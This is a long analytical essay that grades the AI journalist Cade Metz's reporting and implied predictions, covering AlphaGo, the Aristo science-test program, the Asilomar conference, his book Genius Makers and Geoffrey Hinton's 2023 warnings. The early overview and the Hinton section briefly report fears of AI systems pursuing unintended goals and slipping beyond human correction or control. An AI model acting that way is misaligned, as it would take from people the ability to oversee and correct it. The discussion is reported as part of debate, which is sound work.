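# Cade Metz's reporting on deep learning and AI risk, from Wired to the New York Times

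## Cade Metz's career and how a reporter's predictions can be judged

Cade Metz is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) for the New York Times. He has written about AI since the 2010s, when he worked at Wired magazine and few people outside computer science had heard of the methods behind today's chatbots. Because he writes for readers outside the field, his articles convey, often implicitly, a view of how far the technology will go and how worried people should be about it.

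Metz grew up in Raleigh, North Carolina, where his father, an IBM engineer, helped develop the barcode, according to the Computer History Museum's biography *Cade Metz*. He studied English at Duke University, took programming and mathematics courses on the side, interned as a programmer at IBM and wrote a novella for his honors thesis. After graduating in 1994, he became a researcher at PC Magazine. He was writing for the magazine six months later and stayed a decade, he recalled in an interview for the Duke English Department's *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021). He then became US editor of The Register, a British technology news site, before moving to Wired.

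The Times hired Metz in 2017. In a memo to staff, which Talking Biz News published, the business editor Dean Murphy wrote that Metz had spent six years at Wired and read technical papers for fun. Metz's first book, *Genius Makers*, came out in March 2021 and draws on hundreds of interviews, according to its publisher, Penguin Random House. He was still covering AI in 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described talking to him that February for a Times article about a social network for AI bots.

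Metz has published far more than anyone could sensibly grade. His expectations about AI show most clearly in these texts:

- March 2016, Wired: reports on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, including Metz's *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (2016).
- February 2017, Wired: an article on a conference of AI researchers at Asilomar, California.
- September 2019, the Times: a report on Aristo, a program that passed a school science test.
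- February 2021, the Times: an article on the blog Slate Star Codex and the Rationalists, the community around it, which was early to worry about AI.
- March 2021: *Genius Makers*.
- May 2023, the Times: a report on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google.
- May 2025, the Times: an article on why human-level AI is unlikely to arrive soon.

### The technology and the quarrel over it

Most of these texts concern neural networks, which are programs made of many adjustable numerical connections. Programmers train a network instead of setting those numbers by hand. They give it an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and let an algorithm adjust each connection slightly to reduce the error, repeating this millions of times. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, uses neural networks with many layers of connections, each working on the output of the one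 before.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error instead of from the right answers, and it gets a reward when the result is good. AlphaGo improved this way by playing against itself. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This ability is the basis of ChatGPT and its rivals.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. There is no agreed test for it, which makes predictions that it will or won't arrive hard to judge. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all such tasks. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

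Researchers disagree sharply about that last idea. Those who fear a loss of control argue that companies are building systems whose workings nobody fully understands, that these systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that people could not correct a machine much more capable than themselves. Some think there is little time. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, warned that on current trends AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, though he added that it might not.

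The other camp calls this a distraction. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Other critics object mainly that newspaper coverage of extinction draws attention away from biased software that is already making decisions about people's jobs and liberty. The two camps disagree partly about how fast the technology will improve and whether its makers can control it, which are questions of fact, and partly about priorities, which no benchmark result will settle.

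A reporter has to decide how much room to give each camp, and Metz's own taste is a small clue to how he decides. When the Duke interviewer asked which of his articles he most wanted people to read, he picked two from 2020, both about AI already in use. One was about people who befriended a chatbot during quarantine, and the other was about algorithms that help decide who goes free.

### Why a reporter is hard to score

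A forecaster's predictions are simple to score. Suppose that in early 2016 someone had given a 20 percent chance that a program would score 90 percent on an eighth-grade science test by the end of 2019. A program did. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so this forecast would get (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A forecast of 70 percent would get (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower is better. After a hundred forecasts like these, one can tell who is good at forecasting.

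Metz gives few dates and no probabilities. More often he makes implied predictions, which commit him to something about the future without specifying when it will happen or how likely it is. He attributes many of the boldest claims in his articles to researchers and executives, and quoting them does not mean he agrees. Only own-voice claims, the ones he makes in his own narration, should count when judging his predictions.

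Headlines are a separate problem because newspaper editors usually write them. The headline is often the most confident sentence in the article and the only one many people read.

Metz told the Duke interviewer that most of his articles run between 1,200 and 3,000 words, which allows only a glimpse of a topic. Every article has to omit something, so its framing (what it puts first, whom it quotes, and what it leaves out) can mislead readers even when every sentence is true.

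Four questions help with any given claim:

1. Whose claim is it: Metz's, a source's or a headline writer's?
2. Could anyone check it?
3. What happened?
4. What did the framing leave out?

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. A prediction is *borne out* if events went in the direction it predicted, and *not borne out* if they went the other way. It is *too vague to score* if almost any outcome would fit, and *still open* if it is clear enough to check but it is too early to do so. These verdicts apply only to the part of a claim that is about the future, since a statement about the present is already right or wrong when it is published.

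Murphy wrote in his memo that Metz "sees quantum computing as a potential next wave." Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of particles. The prediction is too vague to score because the word "potential" makes it true whether or not these computers transform industry. The sentence is also Murphy's paraphrase, not Metz's own prose. It would be unfair to credit Metz for it or hold it against him.

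Hindsight can distort these judgments by making past events seem to have been obvious and old articles look either prophetic or foolish. An undated festival biography, SV Authors Fest's *Cade Metz*, credits him with having seen the AI revolution coming long before ChatGPT was famous. That may be true, but covering AI was his job, and writing about a technology early is not the same as predicting what it would do. The best way to guard against hindsight is to ask what informed people believed at the time.

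Memorable sentences can also mislead, because people share a line that later events contradicted but not the dozen accurate, dull sentences in the same article. A handful of texts chosen because they are interesting is therefore not a fair sample for calculating a percentage of correct predictions.

### A worked example: the eighth-grade science test

In March 2016, Metz noted in Wired that AlphaGo "can't pass an eighth grade science test." Ten years later, the line looks like a bad prediction about AI.

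Metz made the claim in his own voice, and it was unusually easy to check. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a Seattle laboratory founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had just finished a public contest on exactly this task. Metz had covered the contest in "The Best AI Still Flunks 8th Grade Science," which appeared in Wired on February 16, 2016, according to AI2's *News Articles*.

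*Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016), the organizers' account of the contest, reports that 780 teams took part over four months and 170 submitted a final program. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would earn 25 percent. A plain keyword search of Wikipedia scored 40.7 percent on the final test. The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31 percent, and the next two teams finished within about a point of that.

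Linhart's program combined 15 smaller statistical models. Some of their inputs came from searching study guides, textbooks and Wikipedia for text that matched each answer, and others came from the form of the question, such as the length of the answers. He estimated that search alone could reach 55 percent. The programs did well when the answer could be found on some page and badly when someone had to work it out. One harder question was how a city could encourage people to save energy. The right answer was to lower bus and subway fares. Choosing it requires knowing that lower fares draw people out of their cars and that fewer cars burn less fuel.

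Whether 59 percent counts as failing depends on the pass mark, and TNW (2016) joked that it was either an F or a gentleman's C. Still, nobody at the time claimed that a machine had mastered the exam, and Metz's sentence was true when he wrote it. Taken literally, it was hardly news, since AlphaGo could only play Go and could not have read the first question. The sentence has a point only as shorthand for the broader claim, also true, that a machine could beat a champion at Go while no machine could do a thirteen-year-old's homework. The contest's organizers drew the same contrast a few weeks later, when they opened their paper by asking whether successes like AlphaGo's were confined to certain kinds of problems.

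In September 2019 Metz himself reported that AI2's own program, Aristo, had overcome the barrier by correctly answering more than 90 percent of the questions on an eighth-grade test and more than 80 percent on a twelfth-grade one. Slashdot's *A Breakthrough for AI Technology* (2019) reproduces the opening of his Times article, which includes these results. GeekWire reported the exact figures as 91.6 and 83.5 percent.

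Aristo ran eight problem-solvers side by side. One looked up answers, while others checked lists of related concepts or reasoned about how one quantity affects another. The system then weighted their scores to pick an option. When asked what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, Aristo retrieved the fact that particles move faster as they get hotter. It linked "melted" with heat and "faster" with "more rapidly," and chose the answer that the particles move more rapidly. The system relied heavily on deep learning and built on new language models such as Google's BERT. Peter Clark, who led the project, told GeekWire that Aristo could now handle questions like the bus-fare one from the 2016 contest.

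The two headline scores are not strictly comparable, because the 2016 contest used questions licensed from private companies and Aristo took New York's Regents exams. But both tests were multiple choice and left out diagrams, and Aristo's score on the Regents questions had risen from roughly 60 percent in 2016, so the improvement was real.

Aristo had limits, and Metz reported the main ones. He wrote that it was built only for multiple-choice tests and that AI2 had removed every question with a picture or diagram. He also quoted Jingjing Liu, a Microsoft researcher, who said the technology could not be compared with real students and their ability to reason. Mind Matters (2019) reproduced the quotation in a critical article that accused the Times of gushing and agreed with Liu. Clark told GeekWire that Aristo also struggled with hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if someone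 pulled the leaves off a plant.

The headline on the first page of the print business section, "A Breakthrough for A.I. Technology," was less careful, and an essay from Arrowsmith Press called it brash. An editor may well have chosen the headline, but the laboratory was already enthusiastic. Oren Etzioni, AI2's chief executive, also used the word "breakthrough" in his email to GeekWire.

One claim Metz made in the 2019 article is more doubtful than its headline. He wrote that a science test cannot be mastered just by learning rules and "requires making connections using logic." The 2016 results suggest that this is only partly right, since search and surface clues had already been enough for Linhart to answer more than half the questions correctly. The claim is more plausible for the remaining questions, though we cannot tell from a high score whether Aristo answered them using anything a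 person would call logic. The article also contained an implied prediction, that the leading laboratories were rapidly improving machines' ability to understand and respond to ordinary language. That prediction proved correct. ChatGPT appeared three years later, and general-purpose language models have since gone well past eighth-grade science, including questions with diagrams.

Expert opinion gave Metz no clear signal in 2016 of how soon software would pass the test. The three winning teams thought that scores of 80 percent and above would take a deeper kind of reasoning about meaning, and Etzioni said in 2019 that nobody would have expected such rapid progress even a year earlier. That was an overstatement, since the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2016) wrote in April 2016 that it did not seem far-fetched for people to build such software soon. But "soon" is vague, and a reporter who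 trusted Lemire's hunch over the contest results would have been right mostly by luck.

The 2016 sentence was accurate when Metz wrote it. Reading "can't" as "never will" would turn it into a forecast that machines would go on failing such tests, which was clearly not borne out, but Metz never made that forecast. He also didn't indicate how long machines might keep failing, so someone who read the sentence in March 2016 and next read the Times in September 2019 would have been surprised.

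## Event reports for Wired: the AlphaGo match and the Asilomar conference

In March 2016, Metz went to Seoul to watch AlphaGo play five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had been the strongest Go player of the previous decade. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had built the program. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match, but Fan ranked far below Lee. Lee expected to win but lost four games to one.

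Metz wrote *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* after the second game and *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* when the match ended. A longer article, *What the AI Behind AlphaGo Can Teach Us About Being Human*, followed in May.

### How AlphaGo worked

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A player has around 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts around 150 turns, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences of moves. No computer can check them all. A program can check fewer by considering only a few moves at each turn and by stopping its search well before the end of the game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained one neural network for each of these shortcuts.

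The policy network suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games between people on an internet Go server, until it could predict the human's next move 57 percent of the time. The previous record was 44 percent. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game an algorithm made the winner's moves a little more likely and the loser's a little less. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

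The value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, was harder to train. When DeepMind used whole human games, the network memorized the results, because consecutive positions differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. The team avoided this by having the program play itself 30 million more times and using a single position from each game.

Before each move, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a search that simulated many possible continuations. At each step of a simulation, it chose the move with the highest score, which was the average result of earlier simulations through that move plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the policy network's estimate of how likely a human expert would be to play the move, and N is how often the search has already tried it. The program therefore tried likely human moves first and gradually turned to less likely ones. Where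 each simulation stopped, it evaluated the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, crude playout to the end of the game. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, says in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that AlphaGo combined existing methods at a very large scale and with careful engineering.

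Metz's explanation for Wired's readers was sound except on one point. He wrote that during self-play AlphaGo tracked which moves won the most territory. That is an easy mistake to make, since territory decides who wins, but the reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Suppose one move gives a 90 percent chance of winning by half a point and otherwise loses by half a point, while another gives a 60 percent chance of winning by 20 points and otherwise loses by 20. A program that maximizes territory would choose the second move, which gains 4 points on average, compared with 0.4 for the first. AlphaGo would choose the first, because its expected reward is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the second.

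### Moves 37 and 78

*In Two Moves* is about one move by each player. In game two, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the professional commentators, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer it. DeepMind's engineers found that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000. Lee won game four with move 78, to which the program had also given odds of 1 in 10,000. Metz treated the matching numbers as a sign that human and machine were both capable of genius.

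Google did publish both numbers after the match. Each is the same network's estimate of how likely a person would be to play the move, so neither measures brilliance. The numbers also affect AlphaGo's search, which gives a larger bonus to moves with a higher probability, P. A move with P = 0.2 has to be tried 1,999 times before its bonus falls to that of an untried move with P = 0.0001. AlphaGo found move 37 because its simulations kept going well once it tried the move. It had probably searched very little among the replies to move 78, because its network rated that move so unlikely.

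Lee later attributed his win to a likely bug in the program, CNN (2019) reported. According to The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he felt that he had cheated in game four and played game five honestly. He seems hard on himself, since finding an opponent's blind spot is a large part of any competitive game. Still, his explanation makes move 78 a weaker example of human creativity than Metz suggested.

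### What Metz's access could show

Metz spoke in person with Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, so he could explain within days what the program had calculated at move 37. He could also describe the mood in the building, including the sadness many spectators felt when Lee lost, which no technical paper would have recorded. But DeepMind kept him out of the team's room during game five.

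Metz could not learn from attending the match whether the technology would work outside Go, so he relied largely on people who had built it and wanted it to matter. Before the match, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that they hoped to extend its general-purpose methods to climate modelling and analysing disease. Google complained in a post afterwards that people had billed the match as "man vs. machine" when AlphaGo was "really a human achievement." Metz's two largest conclusions were that the methods would spread to science and that people should stop thinking of human against machine. Both could be right, but they are too close to the company's own conclusions to count as independent evidence.

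Metz tempered the optimism by listing things AlphaGo could not do, such as passing an eighth-grade science test. Google also wrote that it was still a long way from AGI.

### Robotics and scientific research

Metz wrote that the technologies behind AlphaGo were poised to "reinvent everything from robotics to scientific research." Whether that came true depends on which technologies he meant.

On the broad reading, he meant deep learning and reinforcement learning in general, and later scientific results have supported him. In 2020, DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, more than 3 million researchers now use the AlphaFold database. AlphaFold 2 earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical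 conjectures that had been open for decades.

On the narrow reading, which covers only AlphaGo's combination of policy network, value network and tree search, the record is more modest, with useful engineering gains but hardly a reinvention of science. Hassabis presents AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve, an agent that discovers algorithms, as part of AlphaGo's legacy, but Dean writes that neither seems to descend from AlphaGo conceptually, despite the names. The applications she counts include about 4 percent better rate control for YouTube's video compression and improvements of 5 to 30 percent in areas such as chip layout and sorting routines.

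Hassabis calls AlphaProof, a mathematics program, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. It combines language models with the reinforcement learning and search of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An advanced version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Hassabis describes its approach only as "inspired by AlphaGo."

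Today's reasoning models get their broad knowledge from learning to predict text, which AlphaGo never did. Much of their skill at long chains of reasoning comes from later reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, a process that resembles AlphaGo's self-play. AlphaGo's tree search has carried over less well. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search, the kind AlphaGo used, while developing its R1 reasoning model but had trouble scaling it up. Text offers far more possible continuations than a Go board, and the company found it hard to train a network to judge a half-finished argument.

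So language models deserve much of the credit for the mathematics of 2026, and reinforcement learning deserves a substantial share. Metz's claim about scientific research holds up if read broadly, which is the more natural reading because he was writing about technologies that Facebook and Microsoft also used. But nothing in the 2016 articles suggested that language models would be how it came true. His claim about robotics is still unresolved, and Hassabis's account of ten years of AlphaGo's impact does not mention robots.

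### "It's human and machine"

Metz's best evidence that people would improve by working with AI was Fan Hui, who had spent five months playing against AlphaGo after losing to it. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Wired reported that his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300 in that time. One player's rise in the rankings is weak evidence that people in general would improve.

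Much better evidence came in 2023, when Shin, Kim and colleagues published *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to find the move it would have played and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. Their Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the difference between those chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55 percent of the time and the professional's 51 percent, the professional scores 96.

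The quality of play was comparatively flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and strong Go programs became available. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1. A novel move is the first in a game to create a sequence that nobody in the records had played. Novel moves used to score about 0.6 points worse than others, but after 2016 the gap shrank to about 0.1.

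Memorizing the computer's openings may account for some of the players' improvement, but not all of it. When Shin and colleagues discarded the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and players can't have been reciting those, because by move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence with no precedent in the records. Professionals also responded better when their opponents departed from the program's preferred line.

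The study compares play before and after AI, with no group of professionals who went without it, so other changes around 2017 could have contributed to the rise. AI is still by far the most likely cause, because the rise was sudden and followed decades of little change. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game. It also uses a Go program to judge whether players improved, which could favor those who picked up a similar style from studying such programs. Shin and colleagues left open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

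Lee said in a July 2026 lecture that AI had widened the gap between the top Go players and the rest because the best made better use of it, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026).

Professional Go players have improved by learning from these machines, as Metz predicted. But the software doesn't need people, although the phrase "human and machine" suggests a partnership in which each side needs the other. The study measured people playing alone after learning from software. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, resigned against KataGo after 245 moves in the first game of a three-game match (Lee Bok-jin, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*).

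### Lee's passion for Go

Metz also wrote that playing AlphaGo had rekindled Lee's passion for the game. This can only have come from Lee or from someone who had talked to him. It may well have been accurate that week, but it was a very poor guide to what followed.

Lee retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated." In 2024 he told the Times that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that his "entire world was collapsing," as quoted in The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he retired because he could no longer enjoy the game.

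Lee explained this most fully to Yeon Ji-an (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He had learned Go as an art, which should have no correct answers, and had hoped to inspire others by showing where the game could go next. Once players had to study and follow AI, he said, that role lost its meaning. He joked that he was in a way the first person to lose his job to AI. In October 2026, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) described his new television series, "Unemployed Lee Se-dol," in which he tries work that AI can't yet do, including washing high-rise windows.

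Lee's view is not wholly bleak. He told Yeon that he would certainly play AlphaGo again and considered it an honor to have been first. In *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), he wrote that students can learn far more by studying games AI has played, and that he was quite optimistic about the technology. That essay appeared on Google's website, so it deserves less weight than what he told reporters. Even so, Lee seems to accept that AI made people better at Go. But he lost his reason for playing, which no index of decision quality would detect. The hopeful prediction implied in Metz's article did not come true.

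### Asilomar and the middle class

Metz's February 2017 article for Wired, *The AI Threat Isn't Skynet. It's the End of the Middle Class*, covered a private conference he did not attend. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had brought AI researchers, economists and others to Asilomar the month before. Metz relied on videos of the talks and on interviews with participants.

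Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and the economy at MIT, told the conference that he was less worried about an AI attacking humanity, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, because, if current trends continued, "people are going to rise up well before the machines do." He showed data indicating that middle-class job creation had been weak since the 1980s, with most new jobs at the top or bottom of the pay scale. McAfee thought that better education and support for entrepreneurs could reverse the trend. He told Metz that several leading researchers later warned him in the hallways that he was underestimating how fast AI would change things. Oren Etzioni of AI2, who had long argued that superintelligence was too remote to be an urgent concern, was also more concerned about jobs.

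People at the conference took superintelligence more seriously than the headline suggests. Hassabis, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were among those who discussed it on a panel, and the 23 principles that came out of the meeting include one on how people should develop it. Metz's emphasis had also shifted. *In Two Moves* had mentioned fears that machines would take jobs and that they would escape human control, and had called both worries "healthy" on some level. The 2017 headline presented them as alternatives, but AI could put people out of work and also become hard to control. McAfee and Etzioni's argument was about which problem would come first, and it doesn't show that the later one is imaginary.

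The article implied that AI would threaten office work as well as factory and driving jobs, quickly enough to shrink the middle class. McAfee's data could not establish this, because the trend he described began long before deep learning. Michigan Public (2023) gives the usual explanation for that trend, which is that computers made highly educated professionals more productive and better paid, while machines and software replaced many mid-level factory and office jobs. AI need not repeat the pattern. The MIT economist Autor (2024) argues that it could help rebuild the middle class by letting more people do work that now requires elite training. But by his own premise, expertise earns higher pay only while it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it widely could also lower that pay.

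Studies of AI's effect on the labor market have had mixed results. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used US payroll records to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to the others since late 2022. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found essentially no effect on earnings or hours among 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, which sells AI models, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed US workers but some signs that employers were hiring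 fewer young people.

These findings are compatible, because a company can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone or cutting pay. They also fit Metz's warning about office work, which was less obvious in 2017, when public discussion centered on robots and self-driving trucks. His prediction has held up on office work's exposure to AI, but it is still unclear whether the middle class will disappear. The clearest losses so far are among people at the start of their careers, and none of these studies follows them long enough to show whether they find comparable work elsewhere.

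## Interviews with researchers: "Genius Makers" and Hinton's departure from Google

Hackford's *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (2021), an account of a talk Metz gave that spring, reports that the match in Seoul also gave him the idea for his first book, *Genius Makers*. The book draws on interviews with more than 400 people over eight years, which let Metz reconstruct private meetings that no journalist had attended.

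The central figure of "Genius Makers" is Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born professor at the University of Toronto who kept working on neural networks for decades while most AI researchers thought them a dead end. In 2012 he and two graduate students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that recognized objects in photographs far better than rival programs. The three then formed a company that consisted of little more than themselves. The prologue describes how Hinton, who could not sit down because of a bad back, auctioned the company that December from a hotel at Lake Tahoe. Google outbid Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu, and paid $44 million.

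The rest of the plot follows from that sale, as technology companies compete for the few people who understand the method. In his Financial Times review, *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, John Thornhill noted that top researchers could command salaries like those of NFL quarterbacks. Gilbey (2021) retells, in a review titled *Genius Makers*, the story of a researcher who was due to take the train home from a conference. Prospective employers flew him across the Atlantic by private jet for meetings and had him home by the time the train arrived.

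### A history told by the winners

For most of this period, AI researchers belonged to two camps. One wrote explicit rules for machines to follow, and the other, Hinton's, trained neural networks on data. Hinton's camp won, and most of Metz's main characters come from it.

People like these are excellent witnesses to who offered what to whom, and to their own thinking at the time. Gilbey had interviewed at least four of the people in the book himself and recognized them in Metz's portraits. He expected later historians to treat Metz's interviews as "a seam of pure gold."

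The researchers are less reliable on why they succeeded. Hinton stuck to an unpopular idea and turned out to be right, which makes stubbornness look like good judgment. Other researchers were just as stubborn about ideas that failed, but Google did not buy their companies and few reporters want to write about their lives. Nobody can tell from the successful researchers alone whether stubbornness makes success more likely.

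Metz did include some of the people on the losing side of deep learning's rise. Chris Brockett, a computational linguist, had spent nearly seven years writing language rules by hand when he realized that machine learning would make them obsolete. He had a panic attack so severe that colleagues rushed him to the hospital, according to a newsletter review also called *Genius Makers*. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, features in a chapter called "Debate." But its epigraph, listed in the table of contents on Barnes & Noble's *Genius Makers* page, is a joke that however long the rapid progress lasts, "Gary will still argue it is about to end."

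The first chapter is about a forecast that went wrong in Metz's own newspaper. In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell psychologist, demonstrated an early neural network called the Perceptron. After about 50 examples, it could tell whether a card had a square on its left or right side. A later version scanned printed letters with 400 light sensors. It gave a high weight to spots that were usually black on cards showing an A, and identified a new card as an A when most of those spots were black. The Times reported that the Navy expected the device to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Rosenblatt later blamed the press for the hype, though Metz makes clear that Rosenblatt had supplied much of it himself.

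Rosenblatt had also predicted that such machines would recognize faces, take spoken commands and translate languages. Neural networks now do all of these things, but roughly half a century later than he expected. His rival Marvin Minsky doubted that networks could handle anything beyond simple tasks, and for decades he looked right. Even an honest interview with either man in the 1960s would have been a poor guide to when the technology would work.

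### AGI, bias, weapons and China

In the chapter on AGI, titled "Religion," the roboticist Sergey Levine likens belief in AGI to a faith. Among believers, Hassabis thought AGI might arrive by the end of the century, while Sam Altman of OpenAI thought it might take only a couple of decades. Much of the fear of superintelligence in the book comes from Elon Musk, including his worry that Google's co-founder Larry Page might "produce something evil by accident." DeepMind's founders took the prospect seriously enough to ask Google for an independent ethics board to oversee any AGI they built, and for a ban on military use of their technology.

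Thornhill found the book colorful and meticulously researched but complained, fairly, that the ambition to build AGI went "largely unchallenged." Metz could have pressed Hassabis on what a system would have to do for him to call it AGI and what result would make him push back his date. He could have asked Marcus which achievement would change his mind. Experts disagreed so widely in 2021 that a reporter had good reason not to take a side, but without such questions readers had little except the personalities to judge by.

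Metz's own view at the time was skeptical. In Hackford's summary of his talk, AI was not even close to humanlike general intelligence, because recognizing words or faces is very different from reasoning. Kirkus Reviews' *Genius Makers*, which gave the book a starred review, took from it that a deep learning system accomplishes a single task, so that an unbeatable chess program can't play *Jeopardy!*

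That description was already becoming outdated. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a single language model that could write articles, translate and produce computer code, and Metz covered it for the Times that November. The book does describe the progress of language models such as Google's BERT. But a reader in 2021 would have understood who was likely to build ChatGPT and why their competitors would rush to copy it, and still not have expected one program to be useful for so many things.

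When Times Higher Education asked Metz what ordinary people should worry about, he named autonomous weapons, systems biased against women and people of color, and disinformation that looks real, but not AGI. Disinformation and military AI both became larger political issues after 2021. So did competition with China, which the book covers in a chapter called "Hubris" and which Kirkus Reviews singled out. Loss of human control, which Metz did not name, also moved from the edge of public debate to near its center.

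He covered bias in more detail in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021), a Times article adapted from the book. It explains well how a system can become prejudiced without anyone designing it to be. Clarifai, a New York start-up, trained a pornography filter on pictures from pornography sites and stock photo services. The people in the stock photos were mostly white, unlike those in the pornography, so the network began to treat Black skin as a sign of pornography. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They were wrong about 1 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women Microsoft's was wrong about 21 percent of the time and IBM's 35 percent.

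PrometheusRoot's review of *Genius Makers* objects that ethics and bias take up only about ten pages, that most of the eight women Metz names appear in those pages, and that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, barely appears. The review is a shaky source, since it praises the book's account of Hinton leaving Google, which happened two years after publication. But a reviewer quoted by Book Marks also wrote that "contributions are overlooked," and both omissions look worse now than they did in 2021. Today's reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. And shortly before the book came out, Google forced out the researcher Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper she had written with Margaret Mitchell and others on the risks of large language models, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared.

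The praise also needs some discounting, because Penguin Random House prints endorsements from Oren Etzioni, whose laboratory Metz had covered for years, and from other people in the industry. The book may be accurate, but its subjects' enjoyment of it is poor evidence that Metz asked them hard questions.

### What Hinton told Metz in 2023

In late April 2023 Metz interviewed Hinton for the Times in the dining room of his Toronto home. The article appeared on May 1 under the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead." Hinton, then 75, said a part of him now regretted his life's work. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. The language models of 2022 had changed his mind. He still considered them inferior to the brain in some ways, but suspected that what went on inside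 them was "a lot better" in others.

Hinton's immediate fear was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person could no longer know what was true. He expected chatbots to threaten the jobs of paralegals, personal assistants and translators. In the longer term, he feared autonomous weapons and AI systems that picked up unexpected behavior from their training data, especially once people let these systems run the code they wrote. He thought only global regulation could stop the race between companies, but he doubted it would work because nobody could know who was building the technology in secret.

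Synthetic pictures and video are now widespread. The claim about the average person is too vague to assess. Translators and assistants face more competition from software, and the drop in hiring of young people in exposed occupations fits Hinton's warning. He has since become blunter about who is responsible, saying in September 2025 that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers" and blaming capitalism, not the technology, according to Fortune (2026).

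Metz reported Hinton's conclusions accurately but left out the two arguments that best explain them. The first is that a company can run thousands of copies of one neural network, train each on different data, and then combine the changes to their connections so that every copy gains what the others have learned. People can only share what they know slowly, through speech and writing. Hinton thinks this difference could make digital intelligence superior to biological intelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, an undated summary of one of his talks.

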